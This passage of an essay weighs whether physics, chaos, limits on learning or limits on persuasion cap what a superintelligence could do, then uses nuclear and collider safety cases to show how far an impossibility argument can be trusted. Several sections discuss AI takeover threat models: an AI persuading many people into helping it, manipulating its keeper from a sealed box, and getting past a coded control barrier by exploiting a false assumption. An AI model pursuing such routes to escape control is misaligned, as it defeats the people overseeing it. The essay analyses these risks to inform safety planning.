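Even conventional wires can use less energy than Cannell's minimum. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the outcome of a contest to test his claims. One winner, spxtr, considered a commercial cable 100 metres long that carries a one-watt signal. It loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it uses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's minimum of about 10. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, explained that the tiles are misleading because the voltage in a short wire rises everywhere almost at once, so no bit is being copied from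 one part to the next. The organiser, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

A thick cable would not work inside a chip, and spxtr accepted that, for engineering reasons, real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules. Cannell may well be right that conventional chips have limited room to improve, and Ho and colleagues also found a ceiling within a few hundred times present performance. But we can infer little from Cannell's argument about how capable an AI could become, because an AI can use more power than a brain. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. By his own estimate, an artificial brain a thousand times faster than a human one would need about 10 kilowatts, less than many electric cars use on a motorway, and would give off heat about as intensely as current chips.

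### Lawrence on perpetual motion

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, wrote the blog post that compared investment in superintelligence to a race to build a car without fuel. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he suggests that the missing law might come from thermodynamics. Maxwell's demon fails because its decisions produce entropy, so perhaps a similar law applies to intelligence in general. He has begun looking for one by studying an imaginary system, sealed off from outside observers, whose entropy rises as fast as certain constraints allow. He derives a principle like Landauer's from this system, but says that the work is far from complete and that he has probably made some mistakes.

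Landauer's principle is an established law that applies to every computer, and it leaves room for about a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency over present chips. To turn it into a case against superintelligence, Lawrence would have to show that intelligence requires erasing far more information than anyone now thinks, which he neither does nor claims to do.

In a footnote, he also narrows the comparison, writing that only a "superintelligence singularity" strictly resembles perpetual motion. In its mathematical sense, a singularity is growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. If an AI doubled its capability in a year, then again in six months, then in three, and so on, it would have doubled infinitely often by the end of two years. Physics does rule this out if capability depends on computing power, because a finite supply of energy and matter can support only a finite amount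 of computing.

The narrower claim is therefore well supported, but it gives almost no protection against superintelligence, because growth could stop after 40 doublings, a trillionfold increase, and still be finite. In the main text, Lawrence calls the promise of superintelligence itself as silly as perpetual motion, but the footnote does not support that.

### Estimates of the room left

Forethought tried to estimate how far growth could go before it ran into effective physical limits. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts a more efficient program as if it were extra hardware:

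| Source of improvement | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹² |
| Better chips of the current type | about 10² |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 10⁶ |
| More chips, using sunlight that reaches the Earth | about 10⁵ |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | about 10¹⁴ |

Forethought estimates that software alone would give a 10¹²-fold increase. Better chips would bring the total to 10¹⁸, and more chips would bring it to 10²³ on Earth or 10³² using the whole Sun. These estimates leave out regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought notes that progress could slow long before it reached these limits.

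The hardware figures start from measured quantities, such as the sunlight available and the efficiency of current chips. The software figure has much weaker support. Forethought guessed in March 2025 that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ operations to train, 100,000 times its estimate for a person's lifetime of learning, and took that gap as room for improvement. It added another factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably did not find the best possible brain. If a system of the same ability needed only 10²⁶ operations, the first gap would be 100 rather than 100,000. No law of physics gives the maximum efficiency of a learning program, so the largest part of Forethought's estimate for software and chips is not a physical limit.

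*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a ceiling on the world's total computing. It assumes the best possible conventional chips and 1 percent of the energy the Earth gives off, which would allow about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, that would equal about 800,000 brains for every person alive. The model's lowest figure, 8 × 10³⁴, assumes only today's energy supply and a less optimistic estimate for chips, but still equals more than 300 brains per person.

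### The limits on DeepMind's list

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence. Only the ones from fundamental physics come with general numbers:

| Kind of limit | Examples | Is there a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Speed of light, Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit, Bekenstein bound | Yes |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough | Only for a particular experiment |
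| Physical manipulation | Objects that nobody can make, and the time and energy that making things takes | Only for a particular product |
| Ignorance and lack of control | Incomplete knowledge, imprecise measurements | No general one |
| Complexity theory | Problems that take too many steps | Growth rates, mostly unproved and for the worst cases |
| Logic | Undecidable questions | No |

Bremermann's limit, an older bound on computing speed, is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics faulted bounds of this kind for misreading the uncertainty principle. The Margolus–Levitin theorem has a sounder derivation, and Lloyd used it to calculate a limit about four times as high. But Jordan's objection applies to any bound on computing speed based on energy alone.

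The physical limits that can be given as general numbers are so far above human performance that they are unlikely to block any step in a realistic threat model. The time physical processes take and the need to manipulate objects are more likely to delay an AI, but planners have to calculate the delay for each step. For example, a common laboratory bacterium divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so growing a billion of them from a single cell takes 30 divisions, or ten hours. Faster thinking would not shorten this, but starting with a thousand cells would save more than three hours, so planners would still have to check which conditions the AI could change.

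## Limits on prediction and persuasion

Physical limits on computing leave an AI enormous room to think faster, but most threat models depend more on what that thinking can achieve. In a typical scenario, the AI predicts how people and objects will behave, infers what it needs to know from little data, and persuades someone to help it. Writers have proposed limits on each of these abilities, and the proposed limit on prediction is backed by the most mathematics.

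### The prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. Two starting states that look the same soon lead to very different outcomes, even if the laws of motion contain no randomness. An initial uncertainty δ grows after a time t to about δe^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the system amplifies errors. A forecast becomes useless when the uncertainty reaches the largest error anyone can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ gives the prediction horizon:

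t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day, so λ is ln 2 per day. Suppose also that forecasters know today's temperatures to within 0.1 degrees, and that an error of 6.4 degrees makes a forecast worthless. The error reaches that size after six doublings, so the horizon is six days. Instruments a thousand times better would add about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000, and another thousandfold improvement would add ten more. Forecasting a day one year ahead would require an initial error about 10¹¹⁰ times smaller than the tolerable error.

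An intelligent agent can reduce δ with better instruments and better equations, but λ is a property of the system. Heninger and Johnson describe the result as logarithmic returns to better measurement.

The formula assumes that λ is the same for errors of every size. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is not true of the atmosphere, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. If the first thousandfold improvement in measurement added ten days to the forecast, and each further one added half as many days as the last, the total gain would never exceed 20 days. This is the "real" butterfly effect, and it is the main reason meteorologists have thought that day-by-day forecasts cannot reach much beyond two weeks.

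### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, proves a limit on prediction in a simple case. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm, and a ball bounces between them without friction. If two possible paths reach a disk a tiny distance d apart, the disk's curvature makes them leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap, they are at least 2Ld/R = 5d apart, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and nobody can then predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

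Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. A millionfold improvement, to atomic precision, would add only nine more.

Quantum mechanics allows better than atomic precision for an object as heavy as a pinball, contrary to Heninger's claim. The uncertainty principle limits how precisely a body can have both a position and a velocity, but the limit shrinks as the mass grows. For an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre a second, it would allow prediction of roughly 22 bounces, though the jittering atoms of the disks would spoil the prediction sooner. Heninger overestimated the smallest possible uncertainty about ten-million-fold, but his conclusion barely changes. The number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of the initial precision, so the correction adds only ten.

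### From pinballs to people

Heninger and Johnson want to apply the same reasoning to the human brain. If chaos in the brain amplifies atomic noise until it changes what a person does, even a superintelligence could not reliably predict that person's behavior, which might make the person harder to manipulate.

The evidence gets weaker with each step of this argument. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), part of the same investigation, reviews that evidence. Single neurons can certainly behave chaotically, both in experiments and in the standard equations for them. Parts of the nervous system, such as the retina, can too. If a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic.

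Researchers disagree about whether scalp recordings of the whole brain show chaos or ordinary noise. Chaos is clear during epileptic seizures, when the recordings lose about one bit of predictability every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. AI Impacts says the answer is less clear than its researchers had hoped, and calls the claim that all human behaviour is unpredictable "clearly false". Heninger and Johnson say only that chaos "likely" makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable. The proof applies to the pinball and the experiments to some neurons, while the claim about manipulation is a conjecture.

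The conjecture is also about the wrong quantity, because a manipulator does not need to know the state of anyone's neurons. We can predict weeks in advance that a colleague will come to work on a Monday, even though we could not predict her brain activity for ten seconds. A fraudster who phones a thousand people only needs to know that a few will pay. As one reader of Heninger and Johnson objected, many people already manipulate others well without being superintelligent.

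### Weather forecasts beyond two weeks

Weather is a good test of the limits chaos places on prediction, because forecasters find out every day whether they were right. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather more than about ten days ahead less accurately than historical averages do.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts. They used GraphCast, a model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. In a more precise version with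 61 starting times, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjusted starting conditions required knowing the later weather. Those conditions may not be closer to the truth. A chaotic model can produce very different weather from almost the same starting conditions, so a search that uses hindsight may find wrong ones that happen to cancel the model's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast.

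In a second paper on this problem, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions, which improved the forecasts about as much. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent. Some of the original gain therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's errors, though some probably came from correcting real errors in the starting conditions.

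Vonich and Hakim suspect that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for a month, and that errors in small eddies affect them only weakly. But Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models are trained on data that leave out small, fast motions, so they never learn the rapid error growth those motions cause. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster, somewhat as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts were useful for only 2 days. A model can apparently forecast well because it fails to reproduce the butterfly effect, so its slow error growth is weak evidence about how errors grow in the atmosphere.

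Vonich and Hakim's adjusted forecasts followed the real weather for about a month, even though small disturbances affect the real weather. This shows that a good starting state for GraphCast exists, but not that anyone could find such a state in advance.

Some of the difficulty of forecasting beyond two weeks certainly comes from the AI models themselves. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for a simulated year and found that some became unstable, some drifted, and some stopped reproducing the seasons. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, forecast further ahead by having their model ignore fine detail and predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Five to six weeks ahead, it beat the leading European physics-based forecast on several measures.

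The two-week figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a limit on capability, and it never applied to slow or average features of the weather. It is much safer to claim that day-by-day weather can't be forecast a year ahead. In Vonich and Hakim's adjusted forecasts, errors doubled every 5.8 days, though they warn against treating this as the atmosphere's own rate of error growth. Even at that rate, errors would double about 63 times in a year, so the initial error would have to be about 10¹⁹ times smaller than the largest error the forecast could tolerate.

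### Steering without a forecast

Heninger argues that you cannot plan a consistently successful strategy without being able to predict what will happen, but his essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* contains a counterexample. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that bring it back, so it rarely goes near the disks. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reviewer quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

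The formula for the horizon shows why steering a system is easier than forecasting it. Suppose an agent measures the system with an error δ, then measures again and corrects the system's course at intervals of τ. The error grows to about δe^(λτ) between measurements, so the agent needs to predict only as far ahead as the next correction, however long it intends to keep control. If errors double daily and the agent acts every hour, they grow by about 3 percent between corrections.

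In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) tested whether small interventions could weaken a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, a program made 100 slightly different one-hour forecasts, estimated where a small change would weaken the storm most, and removed water vapour from the air just above the sea there. The best places were about 250 km from the storm's centre. The storm weakened in five of six experiments, and the exception used the smallest interventions. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with the roughly 100,000 needed in an earlier study of ocean cooling.

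Doing this to a real storm would be far harder. The changes amounted to cutting evaporation by 25 to 50 percent in places that kept moving. The program also forecast the storm with the same equations that generated it, which nobody can do for the real atmosphere. Sawada and colleagues do not claim to have shown that cyclones are controllable, but their experiment does show that it is possible to bring about a result three days later without a three-day forecast.

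Steering a chaotic system also has limits. AI Impacts points out that the agent has to act faster than the chaos amplifies disturbances, and on the same kind of thing the disturbances affect. If the disturbances came from single atoms inside a brain, no outsider could correct for them. The agent also has to stay in contact with the system. A reader of Heninger and Johnson suggested that if an AI could keep its influence over someone only by constant intervention, that person could clear their mind by going on a nature retreat.

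Chaos does rule out some plans. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story people tell in which a superintelligence in a sealed box says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, setting off a chain of events that no human could follow. Threat models can leave out such a plan because it needs an accurate forecast of a long chain of human interactions, with no chance to correct it along the way.

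Defenders can also add unpredictability. If guards inspect one of ten doors each night and choose it with a secret and truly random process, no intruder can have more than a 90 percent chance of picking an uninspected door. Greater intelligence cannot raise that figure, although it might help the intruder bribe a guard or tamper with the random process.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the general argument would also rule out successful human planning, yet humans make plans that work in the same chaotic world. To derive a cap on superintelligence from chaos, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. The essay argues that there is no good reason to believe this, and Heninger and Johnson do not offer one. But nobody has shown how much structure is left to find.

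### How much an AI could learn from a few images

Even a perfect reasoner needs information. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation of geniuses that works out the physics of an alien universe from a handful of images, each about four million bits long. He concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

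titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replies that the frames do not contain the necessary evidence. Newton's theory says that any two masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving in parallel. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives a tenth of this, through an arithmetical slip.) Henry Cavendish measured such a force in 1798 with 160-kilogram balls and a delicate balance, which he had to shield from every draught. titotal adds that the apple and the grass in his own sample images were computer graphics, so no law of gravity had shaped either of them.

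Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Near the Earth's surface their predictions differ by about one part in a billion, or a billionth of a metre in a fall of one metre. A pixel might cover a millimetre, which is a million times larger. Averaging N frames reduces random errors by a factor of √N, so the AI would need about 10¹² frames, or a thousand years of video. Even that might not be enough, because the AI would have to estimate the strength of gravity from the same video, and a slightly different estimate would hide the difference.

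Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Picking out one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely theories therefore takes at least about 1,000 bits. A single webcam frame has millions of bits, but only those that would differ if another theory were true help to choose between theories. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, which would look much the same whichever theory were true.

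Solomonoff induction, the standard theory of ideal learning, makes this more exact. The ideal learner considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives each hypothesis an initial weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and updates the weights as data arrive. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates the preference for simplicity with houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The simpler guess for the next number is 4, though it could be 5 if the street used only prime numbers after 1.

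*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts Ray Solomonoff's proof that the learner's squared error, summed over an unlimited future, cannot exceed a figure proportional to K, the length of the shortest program for the true hypothesis. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the sum is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. Guessing 50:50 about a bit that was certain adds 0.5 to the sum, so the learner can make at most about 1,400 guesses that bad.

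This guarantee covers only predictions of the data that the learner receives. A learner can satisfy it by predicting falling apples perfectly, even if it cannot predict Mercury's orbit. If relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, the learner starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of Newton's theory, and frames that both theories predict equally well do not change those odds. Yudkowsky's claim is true in a weak sense, because the ideal learner includes relativity among its hypotheses before it sees any frame. But titotal is right that three frames would give the learner no reason to act on relativity.

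No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and approximations lose much of the guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied learners that fall short of the ideal by a small amount η, measured in bits of average loss. Averaged over all environments, the extra error is at most proportional to η, but in a single rare environment it can reach about η × 2^K. With η = 0.001 and K = 30, that is around a million. Such a learner could have excellent average scores and still fail badly in an unusual situation. This is only the worst case, so planners cannot assume it will happen.

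The remaining limit is that an AI cannot learn a fact that leaves no trace in its data. This gives little protection where humans have already done the experiments, because an AI can read the results. It matters for things nobody has measured, such as how a new molecule behaves in the human body. To find out, an AI would have to run a test or get somebody to run it, which takes time and may attract attention.

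### Forecasting events better than people

Other proposed limits start from human performance. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala uses research on human expertise to ask how far AI could surpass it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in these tasks is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that skilled humans are already close to the minimum error.

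Irreducible error is the lowest average error a forecaster can achieve with the information available. Researchers usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event really has a 70 percent chance, the best possible forecast is 70 percent, and its average score is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. This minimum depends on what the forecaster can observe. For a coin toss, it is 0.25 for most people but close to zero for a robot that films the spinning coin with a fast enough camera.

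ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. For the human benchmark, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, answered 200 questions in 2024. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, the institute gave the superforecasters' combined forecasts a score of 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the original GPT-4 from 2023 scored 0.131. Extrapolating the trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

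In 2025 trained people were still ahead of the models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the models had been improving steadily, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not go far beyond the human level, so models would have to surpass people by a wide margin, not just match them, to refute the prediction.

Scores could level off near 0.08 even if lower scores were possible, because the models may all lack the same information. They are trained largely on human writing, use the same news as human forecasters and often have access to the same market prices. Researchers could check by giving the models new data, such as private polls or satellite images, to see whether the scores improve. They could also run the test in a simulated world where they know the true probabilities. Nobody has yet derived the minimum error for forecasting elections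 from a general principle, as Carnot did for the maximum efficiency of heat engines.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In an experiment published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 1,242 Americans take part in a quiz. Persuaders tried to talk the quiz takers into particular answers, some right and some wrong. The persuaders were either people, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers went along with the AI about 68 percent of the time and with the humans about 60 percent. The AI was more persuasive than the humans even when it argued for wrong answers, although quiz takers earned money for right ones.

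That comes close to persuading people against their own interests, but the stakes were small and the human persuaders had no special training. The result doesn't show that an AI could persuade a trained guard to open a vault, but it is evidence against the idea that ordinary human persuaders are already near the limit of persuasion.

In the largest study so far, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in December 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings were compared with those of a control group. A model trained with ten times as much computation was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased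 it by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Hackenburg's earlier work shows how a plateau can be mistaken for the limit of political persuasion. He and his colleagues tested single written messages from 24 models on about 26,000 Americans, and found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. In the later experiments, a conversation with a model was roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a written message from it. The earlier plateau applied to single messages from models that nobody had trained to persuade.

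Persuasion must have some limit, if only because opinions can't move past the end of a scale that stops at 100. Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right that people are harder to persuade when the stakes are high, since changing an opinion in a survey has no consequences and people resist more when they have something to lose. No study has yet measured how persuasive an AI could be if it had months to gain someone's trust.

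An AI may not need to persuade better than the best humans to be a threat. Fraudsters already talk some people into handing over their savings, which shows that persuasion can work against a person's own interests. An AI with only human skill could hold a million conversations at once, and if one in 10,000 succeeded, it would have a hundred helpers. A cap on persuasion therefore has to limit the number of people an AI can reach as well as its skill with each of them.

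## Using an impossibility argument in a risk estimate

Planners will seldom be certain that a cap is right, but they still have to decide how much to rely on it. Physicists faced the same kind of decision before two experiments that some people feared could destroy the world.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that its explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air. Nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse, which releases energy and heats the nuclei around them. If fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

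Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in the 1946 Los Alamos report LA-602. Air this hot is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The electrons give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared this energy loss with the energy gained from fusion at every temperature. Where they did not know a number, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse.

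The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but at about 100 billion degrees they were only 1.6 times as large.

The bomb's limited energy also left a much wider margin. Some of the particles from fusion fly about 57 metres through air, so a ball of hot air with a smaller radius would lose too much energy to keep the reaction going. To heat a ball with a 57-metre radius to the dangerous temperature, a bomb would have to fission more than a million kilograms of material, even if all the energy stayed in the air. The first bomb fissioned about one kilogram, and the physicists thought that at most 1 percent of a bomb's energy would heat the air this way, so the bomb was too weak by a factor of about a hundred million.

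Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that igniting the atmosphere was simply impossible, not a matter of probabilities. Teller and his co-authors had been less sure and wanted further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and nothing in nature had heated so much air to such a temperature. Later measurements suggest that nitrogen fuses at most about half as readily as Teller's group had assumed.

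### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, scientists from the same laboratory made a serious mistake about fusion. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess for the yield was 6 megatons (the energy of 6 million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

About 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, and most of the rest was lithium-7. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and expected lithium-7 to contribute little. But fast neutrons also turned the lithium-7 into tritium and helium, as The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains, and the calculation had left out this important reaction.

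Radioactive fallout reached several inhabited atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. In *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, an official history, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue that the unexpected yield worsened the exposure but did not cause it, because a bomb of the planned size would also have sent an enormous cloud over the islands.

Kunkle and Ristvet also found that 15 megatons was not a complete surprise. The test's scientific staff had asked the designers to calculate a maximum yield, and the designers sent it by radiotelegram 11 days before the test. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the expected range as only 4 to 8 megatons, but Kunkle and Ristvet cite the telegram. The rule for the whole test series was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, went further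 and set the distances for aircraft by his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

If LA-602 had similarly overlooked a reaction that raised the energy from fusion two and a half times, the gain would have exceeded the loss at the most dangerous temperature, where the calculated loss was only 1.6 times the gain. But the mistake would have made almost no difference to the hundred-million-fold shortfall in the bomb's energy, which was the main reason the case against ignition was strong.

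### The collider reviews

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started in 2008, critics feared that it might produce a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a third kind of quark in addition to the two in ordinary nuclei. Some theories allowed for strangelets that would convert any nucleus they touched into the same kind of matter.

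CERN asked five physicists to review the danger, and they relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that strike the Earth from space. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays had hit the Earth with at least the energy needed to match an LHC collision. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to host about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays had therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, without destroying either.

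Ellis and colleagues acknowledged a gap in the comparison. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and might pass through Earth. But the LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to remain inside Earth.

Several arguments closed the gap. If particles can combine into a tiny black hole, quantum theory implies that it can also decay back into particles, and it should do so almost at once. Stephen Hawking had also predicted that all black holes lose energy as radiation, though nobody had observed this directly. If both predictions were wrong, an electrically charged black hole would still slow down and stop inside the Earth or Sun, so cosmic rays would already have left some there. A neutral one might escape from the Earth, but not from a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far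 denser. Such stars have survived for very long periods, which is evidence of safety that doesn't depend on any theory of how black holes decay.

An earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), had gone through a similar review. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* relied on theory and on two natural experiments: cosmic rays hitting the Moon's surface and cosmic rays colliding in interstellar space.

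The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number means little, because the chance of a mistake in deriving it is much larger.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

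P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and ¬A means that the argument is unsound. A safety report gives only P(X|A). If it declares a disaster impossible, then P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) may not be.

An argument can fail because the theory is wrong, because the model leaves something out, or because somebody miscalculates. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. The theory of nuclear reactions was good enough, but the designers applied it too narrowly. Ord and colleagues used retraction rates to estimate how often scientific arguments fail. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists may do better, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

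One analysis for RHIC used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so we would see a surviving Earth even if most planets were destroyed. They corrected for this by using the Earth's age. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit was below 10⁻¹² a year, so the conclusion still held, but it had depended on an incomplete argument for the first five years that RHIC was running.

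### A one-in-a-billion proof about an AI

Suppose that a control system accepts commands only with a secret code of 30 random bits, and that an AI gets one guess. There are 2³⁰ possible codes, so the AI has about a one in a billion chance, and greater intelligence cannot improve it. But the proof assumes that the code is random, that the AI has learned nothing about it, and that there is no other way in. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that one of these assumptions is false. The overall risk then depends on what the AI can do in that case:

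| Chance that the AI gets in if the proof does not apply | Overall chance that it gets in |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Certain | about 1 in 1,000 |

Even in the first row, the one-in-a-billion chance from the proof makes up only a thousandth of the total. Doubling the length of the code would therefore barely reduce the risk, but adding a separate barrier could reduce it a great deal. If the AI got past that barrier only one time in 100 after beating the code, the risk in the last row would fall to one in 100,000.

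The first row uses the numbers from Ord and colleagues' example, which suit a collider better than a superintelligence. A collider disaster usually remains unlikely even if the safety review is flawed, because nothing is searching for the flaw. An AI that wanted to get in would look for the false assumption and exploit it, so a figure nearer to the last row is more suitable.

### Objections to the formula

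When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for error in the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. The most obvious objection, that an unsound argument could have overstated the risk as easily as understated it, would be a good one if the argument gave a risk of 30 percent.

Ord and colleagues reject some people's complaint that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do it, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90 percent chance that the method is wrong and people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million.

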